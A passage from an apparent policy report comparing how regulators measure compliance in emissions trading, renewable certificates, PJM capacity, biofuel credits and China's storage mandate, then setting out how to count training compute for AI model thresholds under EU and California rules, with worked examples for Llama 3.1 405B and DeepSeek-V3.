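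If the owner in the example had only enough allowances for its actual emissions, it would be 384 short. An EPA notice in the Federal Register (2025) sets the 2025 penalty at $5,053 per excess ton, so the owner would owe about $1.9 million. The penalty started at $2,000 a ton and rises with consumer prices. Payment is due "without demand", so the EPA does not have to send a bill or prove that the owner was at fault. The regulations in EPA's *Excess Emissions* (2015) also have the agency deduct allowances to offset the excess tons.

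### How well the Acid Rain Program has worked

Plants have a strong reason to keep their monitors running, and they nearly always do. EPA (2021) examined about 181 million hours of readings from 3,963 units between 2015 and 2019, and found that plants had measured 99.4% of the data and substituted the rest. The substituted share was 0.9% for sulphur dioxide concentration. About two-fifths of the substituted hours came from the formulas most likely to overstate emissions, so some owners let a monitor stay out of service for a long time or fail repeatedly.

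EPA's *Program Compliance and Market Activity* (2023) reports that every facility held enough allowances in 2022, and the agency reported the same for 2021. But compliance had become very easy by then. According to EPA's *Progress Report* for 2021, the plants emitted 935,750 tons that year, and more than 71 million allowances remained after EPA deducted those it was owed. With such a surplus, the extra 384 allowances in the example would be cheap.

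The recent record is therefore good evidence that the EPA can count emissions accurately, but little evidence of whether the penalty deters anyone. EPA's *2019 Power Sector Programs* puts sulphur dioxide emissions from the plants 94% below their 1990 level. The program contributed to that drop, as did later pollution rules and the replacement of coal by cheaper natural gas.

### Renewable energy certificates

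Many American states require electricity suppliers to get a share of their power from renewable sources. Electricity from a wind farm mixes with everything else on the grid, so a supplier can't show that a particular customer received it. States instead count certificates, each representing one megawatt-hour of renewable generation.

The owner of a wind farm registers it with a tracking system, usually a regional one, and gives its location, capacity and energy source. A meter records how much electricity the farm sends to the grid. For large generators, the grid operator or another approved party normally reports the readings, so the system does not rely on the owner's own figures. The system issues one serial-numbered certificate for each megawatt-hour. A 100-megawatt farm operating at 35% utilisation would receive about 307,000 certificates in a year.

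The owner can sell the certificates, and the registry transfers them to the buyer's account. To meet its obligation, a supplier retires certificates, which the registry then permanently removes from circulation. A supplier with too few certificates often has to make a set payment, known as an alternative compliance payment, for each missing megawatt-hour.

A bundled certificate is sold with the electricity from the same generator. With an unbundled certificate, the buyer gets only the right to claim the renewable generation, and the electricity goes to someone else. A wind farm in Texas might sell its power to a local utility and its certificates to a company in New York. The New York company can then say it uses wind power, but the utility can't make that claim about the same electricity.

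An owner might try to double count a megawatt-hour by obtaining certificates for it from two registries, so registries require the owner to commit each generator's output to only one of them at a time. A buyer might try to use a certificate twice, so the registry retires it after the first use. It is harder to stop a company from selling its certificates and still advertising itself as powered by renewable energy, because the registry doesn't control advertisements. However, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, treats such claims as deceptive.

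States have mostly met their targets, and the tracking systems seem to count megawatt-hours reliably. The main complaint is that buying an unbundled certificate may achieve little. The certificate shows that a wind farm produced a megawatt-hour, but the farm might have done so even if nobody had bought the certificate. This is one reason California allows electricity retailers to meet only 10% of their renewable obligation with unbundled certificates. The buyer may also have used electricity at a different time of day or year. A regulator can therefore measure output accurately and still get less benefit from the rule than expected.

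### Capacity obligations in PJM

PJM Interconnection operates the electricity grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC. It runs a market for electricity and holds auctions in which generators promise to make capacity available during a future year. Electricity suppliers have to pay for enough of this capacity to meet their customers' peak demand, plus a reserve.

PJM pays plants for their accredited capacity, the part of their installed (or "nameplate") capacity that it expects to be able to rely on when supplies are short. In the auction for the year beginning June 2025, PJM rated nuclear plants at 95% of their installed capacity, onshore wind farms at 35% and fixed solar panels at 9%. A typical 100-megawatt onshore wind farm could therefore sell 35 megawatts of capacity.

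Owners of conventional plants must also show that their equipment can reach the output they claim. They test it in summer and winter, report the results to PJM, and can face a charge if the plant falls short. These tests would detect a plant that has lost capacity through age or damage. But owners can generally choose when in the season to test, so staff can prepare and avoid difficult weather.

Temperatures fell very quickly on 23 December 2022 during Winter Storm Elliott. By the following morning, breakdowns and fuel shortages had put about 46,000 megawatts of generation out of action, nearly a quarter of PJM's total. Gas-fired plants accounted for about 70% of the loss. PJM avoided cutting off customers, but many plants failed to provide capacity they had been paid to keep available.

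PJM, a US grid operator, sets penalties in its contracts for power plants that deliver less than their share of what the grid needs during an emergency. It measures the shortfall in five-minute intervals. Under the rates in force during Winter Storm Elliott, the owner owed roughly $3,000 for each missing megawatt-hour, unless it had an accepted excuse such as an outage PJM had approved in advance. The money goes to generators that delivered more than their share. The emergency periods during the storm totaled about 23 hours, so a plant that should have supplied 80 megawatts throughout and supplied nothing would have owed around $5.5 million.

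PJM charged generators about $1.8 billion in total. Lincoln Power, which owned two gas plants in Illinois, filed for bankruptcy. Several companies complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees PJM. They argued, among other things, that PJM had handled the emergency badly and should have excused plants it had not asked to run. In December 2023 the commission approved a settlement that reduced the charges by almost a third, to about $1.2 billion.

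The meters left little doubt about how much each plant had produced, so the parties argued mainly about excuses and PJM's own decisions. The penalty was still negotiated, but good measurement limited what the parties could dispute. PJM also changed its ratings to give more weight to the risk that many gas plants will fail together in cold weather. In the auction for 2025, it rated simple gas turbines without a second fuel at 62% of their installed capacity.

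### Fraud in renewable fuel credits

The Renewable Fuel Standard requires oil refiners and fuel importers to ensure that a certain amount of biofuel goes into the American fuel supply each year. Companies that make or import biofuel generate credits called renewable identification numbers (RINs). A gallon of ethanol earns one credit, while a gallon of biodiesel earns 1.5 because it contains more energy. Refiners can blend biofuel themselves or buy credits from others, and they retire the credits to show they have complied.

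Since 2010 the EPA has run an electronic registry that records each credit from creation to retirement. Producers themselves entered the number of gallons they had made, and the EPA did not have a meter at each plant to check the figure. The registry could prevent a refiner from using a credit twice, but it would record a credit for fuel that was never made in the same way as a real one.

Rodney Hailey, who owned Clean Green Fuel in Maryland, sold more than 32 million credits for about $9 million without making any biodiesel. A court sentenced him to more than 12 years in prison in 2013. Jeffrey Gunselman, of Absolute Fuels in Texas, sold about 48 million false credits and was sentenced to more than 15 years. These two cases and a third in Houston involved about 140 million credits in total.

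The EPA treated a false credit as worthless even if the buyer had acted in good faith, so refiners who had bought these credits had to buy replacements, and many also paid penalties. This gave refiners good reason to investigate their suppliers. But checking a small producer could cost more than its credits were worth, and many refiners preferred to buy only from large companies they knew, so honest small producers lost business.

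In 2014 the EPA completed rules for a voluntary quality assurance programme to restore confidence in renewable fuel credits. A producer that joins hires an independent auditor registered with the EPA, who works to a plan the agency has approved. The auditor visits the plant to check that it could make the fuel the producer claims, and compares the production figures with records of raw materials bought and fuel sold. If everything matches, the auditor verifies the credits in the registry. A refiner that buys a verified credit in good faith has a defence against penalties if the credit later turns out to be false.

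The audits make it much harder to invent a factory's entire output, because the producer would also need convincing records from suppliers and customers. But the audits have not eliminated fraud. In 2017 the EPA decided that the auditor Genscape should replace about 69 million credits it had verified under an interim version of the programme, because two of the producers it had checked were fraudulent. Genscape contested the decision. The EPA also has to supervise the auditors, because the producer pays for the audit and an auditor who asks awkward questions may lose a client.

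The value of a credit also depends on how strictly the EPA enforces the underlying duty. The agency can excuse a small refinery from all or half of its obligation if compliance would cause it disproportionate economic hardship. According to the Federal Register, if the refinery has already retired its credits, the EPA returns them.

### What the working systems share

The more successful systems have five features in common, and the fuel credit system lacked two of them when the frauds took place.

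- **A fixed unit.** A ton of sulphur dioxide or a megawatt-hour means the same at every plant and from one year to the next. PJM's accredited megawatts are less stable, because PJM can change the ratings, but generators know the ratings before each auction.
- **An instrument the regulator can test.** The EPA can compare a chimney monitor with its reference method, and technicians can check an electricity meter against a standard. For biofuel, the EPA had only the producer's figure.
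- **A second party with its own record.** Grid operators record the electricity that generators deliver. Biofuel producers also had suppliers and customers with records of their own, but nobody systematically compared them with the producers' claims until the audits began.
- **A registry.** Each allowance, certificate or credit has an owner, and nobody can use it twice. The biofuel frauds show that a registry is only as good as the measurements entered in it.
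- **A default that makes silence costly.** A plant that fails to measure its pollution has to report a high figure, and a wind farm that fails to report its output gets no certificates.

How a regulator should treat missing data depends on what the company has to gain. A wind farm's owner gets more certificates to sell by reporting more megawatt-hours, so a regulator can safely treat missing output as zero. A coal plant's owner benefits from reporting low emissions, so the regulator has to assume that missing emissions were high. A developer trying to stay below a compute threshold also benefits from a low count, so the authority should assume that its chips were training the model during any gap in its records, unless the developer can show otherwise.

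Regulators can also measure the wrong thing. PJM's seasonal tests showed how much a plant could produce, but customers needed to know how much it would produce in a storm. China's storage mandate had a similar weakness, because officials could count batteries more easily than they could ensure that anyone used them. The FLOP is a fixed unit for measuring training runs, but regulators still have no equivalent of the chimney monitor, a device they can install and test.

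## China's storage mandate: equipment installed but little used

In 2016, about 17% of the electricity China's wind farms could have supplied went unused, and more than 40% in some provinces. This loss, called curtailment, happens when farms produce more power than customers need or the lines can carry. *From scale to system* (Yang, 2026), a report for the energy think tank Ember, explains that the central government set limits on curtailment and promoted storage as a way to meet them. A battery can store surplus power at noon and deliver it in the evening.

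In June 2017 Qinghai became the first province to require new wind projects to install storage, equal to 10% of their capacity. Other provinces first encouraged storage and later made it compulsory, according to Dialogue Earth's *After the mandate*. Yuan (2023), an analyst at the research firm InfoLink, reported that more than 25 provinces had announced policies on pairing storage with renewable energy by July 2023.

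### How the provincial rules worked

Each province set a ratio of storage to new wind or solar capacity. Yuan's explainer for the climate website Carbon Brief, *Q&A* (2025), gives a range of 5% to 20%. In *China's climate policies are forcing renewable energy developers to incorporate costly storage*, Ng cites a consultant who put the ratio at 10% to 30% for large projects in most provinces.

The rules also specified how long a battery had to sustain its full output, generally between one and four hours, because a developer could otherwise meet a ratio in megawatts with a battery that runs flat in ten minutes. Developers mostly built towards the lower end of that range. According to EnergyTrend, a market research site, about 62% of the storage paired with renewables in June 2024 could run for one to two hours and 29% for two to four.

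Bloomberg's *China Rapidly Expands Battery Fleet But Needs to Start Using It* reported in August 2024 that provinces enforced the ratio through permits, and that developers could either build the storage or rent it. Farms with storage also got priority when they applied to connect to the grid. A farm without a connection can't sell electricity, so developers had little choice but to comply.

Suppose a developer builds a 100-megawatt solar farm in a province that requires 10% storage lasting two hours. The developer must provide a battery that can deliver 10 megawatts and hold 20 megawatt-hours. Before the farm connects to the grid, an inspector can read the ratings on the equipment, check them against the permit and perhaps watch the battery charge and discharge once. If the developer has rented its storage, the inspector sees a contract instead of equipment, and would also need to confirm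 that the battery's owner had not rented the same 10 megawatts to another farm.

The inspector can't tell from any of this how much the battery will be used over the next year. Yang gives 350 full cycles a year, or about one a day, as the international standard for good use. At that rate the battery would move 7,000 megawatt-hours a year from one time of day to another, ignoring losses. If the solar farm runs at 15% utilisation, that is about 5% of its yearly output. At 80 cycles a year, the battery would pass the same inspection but move only 1,600 megawatt-hours, or a little over 1% of the farm's output.

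### How little the batteries ran

Batteries paired with wind and solar farms averaged 80 cycles in 2022. Other published figures are harder to compare because some measure how long a battery runs and others convert its activity into hours at full power. The table also draws on Sxcoal's *China new-type energy storage capacity hits 136 GW by end-2025*. Most of the figures come originally from the China Electricity Council, an industry body, or the National Energy Administration.

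| Period | Storage covered | Reported use | What the figure measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | New types of storage, mainly batteries | 6.1% | Output as a share of the potential maximum | Dialogue Earth |
| 2022 | Batteries paired with renewables | 525 hours | Time spent running | Yuan (2023) |
| 2022 | Batteries paired with renewables | 283 hours | Equivalent hours at full power | Yuan (2023) |
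| By June 2024 | New types of storage | 3.74 hours a day | Time spent running | Dialogue Earth |
| First half of 2024 | Storage in State Grid's area, most of the country | 390 hours | Equivalent hours at full power | EnergyTrend |
| 2025 | New types of storage, nationwide | 1,195 hours | Equivalent hours at full power | Sxcoal |

The first figure, 6.1%, could be the share of time that paired batteries spent running at any power, since Yuan's 525 hours are 6% of a year. That may not be quite what Dialogue Earth describes. The paired batteries' utilization was only 3% when measured in hours at full power.

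Bloomberg overstated the problem when it concluded from the 390 hours that the average battery sat idle 91% of the time. A battery running at half power for 780 hours would also be credited with 390. The China Electricity Council's figures for the same six months, reported by EnergyTrend, show batteries running for 4.27 hours a day, the equivalent of only 2.55 hours at full power.

Even a well-used battery spends most of the day idle. The 390 hours came from about 93 full cycles, or roughly four hours per cycle, which suggests that the count includes both charging and discharging. A two-hour battery that completed one full cycle every day would therefore run for only four hours a day. In the United States, which has no such national mandate, the Energy Information Administration's *Table 4.08.C. Usage Factors for Utility Scale Storage Generators* lists battery use at 6.4% in 2022 and 6.6%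 in 2023. The American and Chinese definitions may differ, but a single-digit percentage doesn't prove that owners have neglected their batteries.

Cycles are a better measure of use because they don't depend on how many hours a battery can run. Paired batteries completed about 80 cycles in 2022 and 199 in 2025. Standalone batteries, which connect to the grid separately from any wind or solar farm, went from 146 to 299. Despite the increase, paired batteries still fell well short of 350 cycles in 2025 and completed about 100 fewer than standalone ones. Yang calculates that closing that gap would have shifted another 9.5 terawatt-hours of renewable electricity over the year, roughly what Thailand's solar panels generated.

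### Why owners left batteries idle

Owners made little use of the batteries mainly because running them earned little. A battery returns less electricity than it takes in, and each cycle wears it slightly. If a solar farm receives the same price at noon and in the evening, its owner loses money by storing power, unless the grid would otherwise have turned that power away. By 2024 the grid was turning away little power. Bloomberg gives curtailment rates of 3% for solar and 3.9% for wind in the first half of that year.

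The lack of income also explains why provinces had to force developers to install storage. The consultant in Ng's article said batteries did not pay for themselves under the market rules of the time, so provinces were making developers cover part of the cost from their wind and solar profits. Many developers treated the battery as part of the price of a grid connection, so once they were connected, they already had most of what they had paid for.

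Some batteries could have done little even if their owners had wanted to use them. Wang Zesen, an engineer at a State Grid subsidiary, told Dialogue Earth that some windy and sunny areas lacked the power lines to carry electricity away, and that some storage systems were too small or inflexible to follow changes in demand. Grid operators also preferred using large standalone batteries, which they could monitor and control directly, to using many small ones scattered among wind and solar farms.

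The mandate also encouraged developers to buy cheap equipment. When battery prices rose in 2022, some used lower-quality cells and accepted worse efficiency and a shorter life, according to Yuan (2023). Dialogue Earth cites a report in *China Energy News* that low-quality batteries had created safety risks. An inspector who checked only the rated capacity would have had no reason to reject them.

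A developer could sometimes turn a paired battery into a standalone one and trade its power on the market. But Shandong accepts only batteries of at least 30 megawatts, so the 10-megawatt battery in the example would be too small. Hebei accepts batteries of 10 megawatts or more if they can discharge for at least two hours. Provinces also require a separate meter and equipment that lets the grid operator control the battery remotely, and adding these to an existing site is often expensive.

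It is hard to say how much of the low use the mandate caused. Standalone batteries were also far from fully used, completing only 146 cycles in 2022. Many of them made money by renting capacity to wind and solar farms that needed it to satisfy the mandate, and that income did not depend on running the battery either. Even trading on the market could be unprofitable. Six independent storage companies that traded in Guangdong lost a combined 21 million yuan (about $3 million) in 2024.

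### What the mandate achieved

Yang argues that the mandate still helped cut curtailment from over 17% in 2016 to below 5% between 2022 and 2024, and that it gave China's battery industry its first push.

The claim about curtailment is the weaker of the two. By Yuan's 2023 figures, the batteries paired with renewables could store no more than about 9 gigawatt-hours at the end of 2022. At 80 cycles each, they could have moved at most 0.7 terawatt-hours that year, whereas China's solar output grew by 336 terawatt-hours in 2025. Batteries probably helped in some places, but curtailment had already fallen below 5% when the fleet was too small to explain most of the drop. Yang herself describes the storage requirement as one of several measures.

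The mandate's effect on construction is much clearer. China had 136 gigawatts of new types of storage by the end of 2025, more than 40 times as much as five years earlier. In 2018, when the industry was small, over 70% of large-scale battery capacity was paired with renewable energy. The provinces gave manufacturers reliable customers when few people would have bought a large battery for the income it could earn. As market rules improved, owners could put the batteries already installed to better use.

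### Repeal and the turn to firm capacity

The central government ended the mandate in February 2025. Document 136, reprinted by the Chinese solar industry site Solarbe (2025), bars provinces from requiring storage as a condition for approving a new wind or solar project, connecting it to the grid or letting it feed in power. It also moved renewable energy towards market prices.

The change did not release existing farms from their obligations. Under the Guangdong rules published in Solarbe's *广东“136号文”* (2025), new projects can choose whether to build or rent storage, but farms connected before 1 June 2025 must still follow the old policy. Developers in some provinces hurried to connect by the end of May to secure favourable fixed prices, even though this meant providing storage. Qinghai, where the mandate began, dropped the precondition in a draft published in September 2025 and planned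 to introduce payments for storage capacity, as Solarbe's *青海“136号文”* (2025) reported.

Developers have since built far fewer paired batteries. From January to April 2026, these made up only 8.4% of new storage capacity, while standalone batteries made up 84.7%. This suggests many developers had paired batteries with their farms only because they had to. Total storage capacity still grew 61% in the year to June 2026.

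China's renewable energy plan for 2026 to 2030 instead sets a target for firm capacity, a measure similar to PJM's accredited capacity. ESS News' *China puts battery storage at center of renewable energy strategy* reports that wind and solar projects, together with their storage, should provide firm capacity averaging 8% of their installed capacity by 2030. New large plants will generally have to reach at least 10%.

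For the 100-megawatt solar farm, 10% is again 10 megawatts. The old rule required the developer to own or rent a battery of that size, while the new plan requires the farm to be able to supply 10 megawatts when the grid is short of power, such as on a winter evening after sunset. A battery that is broken or empty at that hour would not help meet the requirement.

Firm capacity is also harder to measure than a battery's rating, which an inspector can read in a few minutes. Somebody has to choose which hours count as shortages, decide how long the output must last and estimate how the plant will perform in conditions that may occur only once in several years. Many provinces have begun paying storage owners for capacity but have not agreed on a definition of "effective capacity", Yao Yi of Greenpeace told Dialogue Earth. PJM faced the same difficulty before Winter Storm Elliott.

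### Existing, working and being useful

Regulators can test batteries as well as count them, as officials in Jiangsu did in 2024. The province had 5.4 gigawatts of new storage by 15 July, when it called on the batteries together in a test and found that they could supply about 5 gigawatts. Eight days later, demand reached a record and the province expected to be about 6 gigawatts short. The batteries supplied about 4 gigawatts, according to the official account that EnergyTrend carried. The account doesn't explain why they supplied less than in the test, so the difference may reflect how operators used the batteries as much as any faults in them.

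A test like this is useful only if owners can't pass it by preparing for the test alone. Germany held auctions from 2020 to 2022 for wind and solar parks combined with storage. *The development of battery storage systems in Germany* (2022), a market review, found that developers had designed some of the batteries only to pass the test for a grid-balancing service. It also describes owners running some batteries very little to slow their ageing.

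Regulators could instead reward owners for each megawatt-hour a battery delivers, as Inner Mongolia began doing for pilot standalone projects in 2023. This gives owners a reason to maintain their equipment, and a meter can record the energy delivered. But an owner paid for every discharge may run the battery when the grid doesn't need it, and a battery kept charged for emergencies may be valuable even if it runs only a few times a year. Low use is therefore a good reason to investigate a battery but not to penalise its owner automatically, especially when the grid operator decides when the battery runs.

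Checking only that the owner has the equipment makes sense when a regulator mainly wants it built quickly, or when the owner will profit from using it well. It works badly when the owner bears the cost and others get the benefit, as was often the case with China's paired batteries. AI developers can be in the same position with safety measures. For example, if a rule required a developer to use a set share of its compute for safety work, the developer could comply by doing work that didn't make its models safer.

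## How to count the computation in one training run

Nobody can read training compute from a finished model, so the developer has to calculate it, either from the size of the model and the amount of data or from the chips it used and how long they ran. The European Commission accepts both methods. The arithmetic is short, but it is harder to decide which computation to include.

### Counting from the model

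For many language models, a developer needs only two figures:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training.

The 6 comes from the two parts of a training step. When the model makes its prediction, each parameter is used in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations. Working backwards to find how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

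A token counts toward D each time the model processes it. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 2.6 billion parameters on 61 billion tokens of data, going through them 164 times. D is therefore about 10 trillion, and the training compute is about 1.5×10^23 FLOP. Counting each token once would give less than 1% of that compute.

The formula leaves out some of the computation in attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. This computation grows with the length of the text the model reads at once. A footnote in the Commission's guidelines treats it as negligible if the model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in that text, which is true of practically every language model. This looks like a mistake, because the 2020 paper on scaling laws that the footnote relies on compares the text's length with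 the model's width, not its number of parameters. The width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, and it is far smaller than the number of parameters. A developer that trains heavily on long documents could therefore follow the guidelines and still undercount its computation.

### Counting from the hardware

The second method needs four figures:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, H is each chip's peak rate in FLOP/s, and U is utilisation, the average share of the peak rate that the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. If the chips are of different types, H is the average of their peak rates, weighted by the number of each type.

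The developer can take N and L from its records and H from the manufacturer, but it has to measure U, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Developers usually calculate U by measuring how many tokens the whole cluster processes each second, multiplying by 6P, and dividing by the cluster's combined peak rate. A hardware count that uses this value of U also depends on the first formula, so the two methods are weaker checks on each other than they seem.

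Without a figure for U, chip-hours give only a maximum for the run's computation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on the companies that rent out computing power, similarly points out that a customer's total use is an upper limit on the size of any single job.

### Llama 3.1 405B, counted both ways

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are useful for practice because their developers published the figures needed for both methods, which most developers of leading models do not do. Both models date from 2024 and are well behind today's best.

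Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 15.6 trillion training tokens. The first method gives:

6 × (405×10^9) × (15.6×10^12) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

Austria's regulator RTR arrived at the same figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*.

Meta also reported about 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic Meta used. Chip-hours already combine N and L, so the developer only has to convert them to seconds. At 40% utilisation, in the middle of the range Meta reported, the second method gives:

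(30.8×10^6 × 3,600) × (989×10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4×10^25 FLOP

The hardware count is about 16% higher. Part of the gap comes from attention, which adds roughly 4% at the text length Meta used for most of the training, and much more in a final stage on long documents. Most of the rest probably comes from applying 40% utilisation to every chip-hour. Meta measured utilisation while training was running normally, but chips also sat idle or repeated lost work after faults. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in one 54-day period. The chip-hours may also include later fine-tuning. The two counts would agree if utilisation averaged about 35% over all the hours.

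Both results are about four times the EU's threshold and less than half of California's, so the difference between them has no legal effect. A careless assumption about utilisation could have one. The Commission uses 50% in its examples, which would put Llama at 5.5×10^25. At 100%, the same chip-hours would yield 1.1×10^26 and put the model above California's threshold.

### DeepSeek-V3 and parameters that sit out

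Llama is a dense model, meaning every parameter acts on every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains many groups of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. About 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any one token.

The formula counts operations, so P has to be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

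6 × (37×10^9) × (14.8×10^12) ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the EU's threshold. Someone who used all 671 billion parameters would get about 6×10^25, six times the threshold, and would wrongly presume the model posed a systemic risk. The Commission offers the formula only for some large dense models and defines P as the total number of parameters, so a developer of a mixture-of-experts model has to use the more general rule of counting the operations in each training step.

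### What 8-bit arithmetic changes

Chips can work faster if they store each number in fewer bits, but the calculations are less precise. DeepSeek did most of its large multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic. It used the H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. The H800's peak rate is about 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and about 1,979 trillion in 8-bit.

DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours for pre-training. The table shows how the choice of peak rate affects the hardware count.

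| Peak rate used | Compute at full speed | Utilisation implied by 3.3×10^24 FLOP | Count if someone assumes 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 9.5×10^24 | 35% | 3.8×10^24 |
| 8-bit | 1.9×10^25 | 17% | 7.6×10^24 |

DeepSeek's chips did the same work in both rows. Utilisation is half as high in the second row only because the peak is twice as high. Multiplying a utilisation figure measured against one peak by the other peak can wrongly double or halve the result, so a developer that mixes formats, as DeepSeek did, should state which peak it used.

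The Commission counts every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision, so switching to 8-bit arithmetic does not reduce a model's total, though it does let a developer reach the threshold sooner on the same chips. California's SB 53 also covers integer (whole-number) operations. The AI Act's threshold refers only to floating-point operations, so a company that found a way to train mainly with integers could argue that much of its computation did not count.

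### Which work to include

SB 53 has the shortest rule. The total includes computation used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer makes to an earlier model. The law does not mention abandoned runs or synthetic data (training examples generated by a model), and it does not prescribe a method for estimating the total.

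Under the Commission's more detailed guidelines, developers should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, and always count any that directly updates its parameters. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, similarly recommended counting work that updates the parameters unless it meets clear criteria for exclusion. They warned that their advice would probably have been different a year earlier, because training methods were changing so quickly.

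Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count nearly everything a developer spends on a project, because they expect developers to move work into any category a regulator exempts. They criticise guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for leaving out abandoned branches of development and repeated calculations. Their main exemptions are for open resources obtained free from others and for work that only reduces risks to society.

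| Work | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count, unless it only reduces risks to society |
| Generating private synthetic data | Count, including discarded examples | Count |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly available | Leave out | Leave out if others made it and it was free |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Leave out | Count, unless it is someone else's open model |
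| Training a reward model, which scores answers | Leave out | Count |
| Experiments that only teach the staff something | Leave out | Count if they were part of the project |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Leave out | Count |
| Safety testing | Leave out | Leave out |

The Commission counts safety training, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, because it changes the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues would exempt it so that developers have no reason to do less of it. They would require a justification that an auditor could check, since companies might describe ordinary improvements as safety work.

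#### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Generating data can take more computation than training on it. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10. The developer must count the computation used to generate all 100, because it needed them to find those 10. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, while training on one takes about 6. If the same model generates the samples and is trained on them, and the samples are equally long, generating the 100 takes 200 units of computation and training on the 10 takes 60. Applying 6 × P × D to the training tokens alone would miss more than three-quarters of the total.

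The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a model may write many answers for each adjustment to its parameters. The Commission has no separate rule for these answers, but its general rule should cover them because they are private, model-generated data that contributes to capabilities.

The Commission exempts public data because a developer may be unable to tell synthetic text from other text it finds online. But a company could abuse this exemption by publishing its own synthetic data before training on it and then leaving out the computation used to produce it. To close this kind of gap, Casper and colleagues suggest requiring developers to count resources they released themselves within, for example, six months before the project began.

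#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Commission excludes the computation used to train the teacher, but if the teacher generates private data for the student, the developer has to count the computation used to generate it.

Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a company might exploit this. The company could train a teacher model with more than 10^25 FLOP, keep it off the European market, and sell Europeans a student model that is nearly as capable but took far less computation to train. The Commission could still designate the student because of its capabilities, but it would first have to notice the model.

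Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 as their example. DeepSeek put the direct cost of training at under $6 million, but it had also used outputs from its reasoning model R1, whose cost it left out. Adding the full totals for both models would count V3's pre-training twice, because DeepSeek built the released version of R1 on V3's pre-trained parameters.

#### Failed and repeated runs

When a large run crashes, the developer restarts it from the last checkpoint and repeats the lost steps. A count based on tokens normally leaves out the lost steps, while one based on all chip-hours includes them. The Commission's guidelines don't address this case directly, but they exclude research that helps only through the lessons people learn from it. That exclusion would apparently cover a branch that the developer abandons.

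Developers may also repeat calculations to save memory. Software can discard intermediate results while the model makes its prediction, then recalculate them during the backward pass. Doing this for the whole model adds about 2 operations per parameter per token, so the chips perform 8 instead of 6. The Commission allows developers to leave out these extra operations, so a count of everything the hardware did could be a third too high for the Commission's purposes.

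### How much the rules can matter

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 200 billion parameters on 6.5 trillion tokens (both figures are invented). It also trains a private teacher model, generates synthetic data, and abandons one branch of development.

| Work | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Counted by the Commission | Counted by Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
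| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Abandoned branch | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Training the teacher | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Safety testing | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16.1 | 9.7 | 15.9 |

The model's training computation is just below 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's rules and well above it under the stricter ones. The difference depends entirely on what the regulator decides to include, so measuring the chips more precisely would not remove it.

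The broader count is harder to get around but also harder to apply, because a laboratory's research benefits many models and somebody would have to decide how much of each experiment to attribute to each one. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will remain unclear. The Commission's narrower list is easier for a developer to follow, but its exemption for teacher models is large enough to undermine the threshold if distillation becomes the usual way to build a flagship model.

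### Where a run begins and ends

The Commission starts counting at the large pre-training run, leaving out earlier small experimental runs, and includes the developer's updates after release. A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by pausing a run and renaming the next stage. Because the count is never final, a model released at 9×10^24 FLOP could cross the threshold a year later through further reinforcement learning.

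When a developer combines several models by averaging or otherwise merging their parameters, the Commission adds up the computation used to train all of them. It does the same when a developer starts training from an existing model's parameters. This rule does not clearly cover systems in which separate models pass their answers to one another. Harned cites a system of six open models connected in this way, which outscored OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of how well models follow instructions. The models' parameters were not merged, so it is unclear whether the system was a single model whose computation a regulator could add up.

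### When another company changes the model

Many companies adapt models that others have trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3×10^25 FLOP, more than the EU's threshold for an entire model. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would be that large.

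If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3×10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. Not knowing the figure can therefore make the test stricter. A company that modifies a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can use up to about 3.3×10^25 FLOP if it knows the original figure, but only about 3.3×10^24 FLOP if it doesn't.

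The one-third rule also leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP and another adds 2×10^24. The total, 1.1×10^25, is above the threshold, but the first company did not cross it with its own work, and the second added less than a third of what the first used. It seems that neither would have to notify the Commission, although a single company that did all the work would. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could reach a different view based on the model's capabilities.

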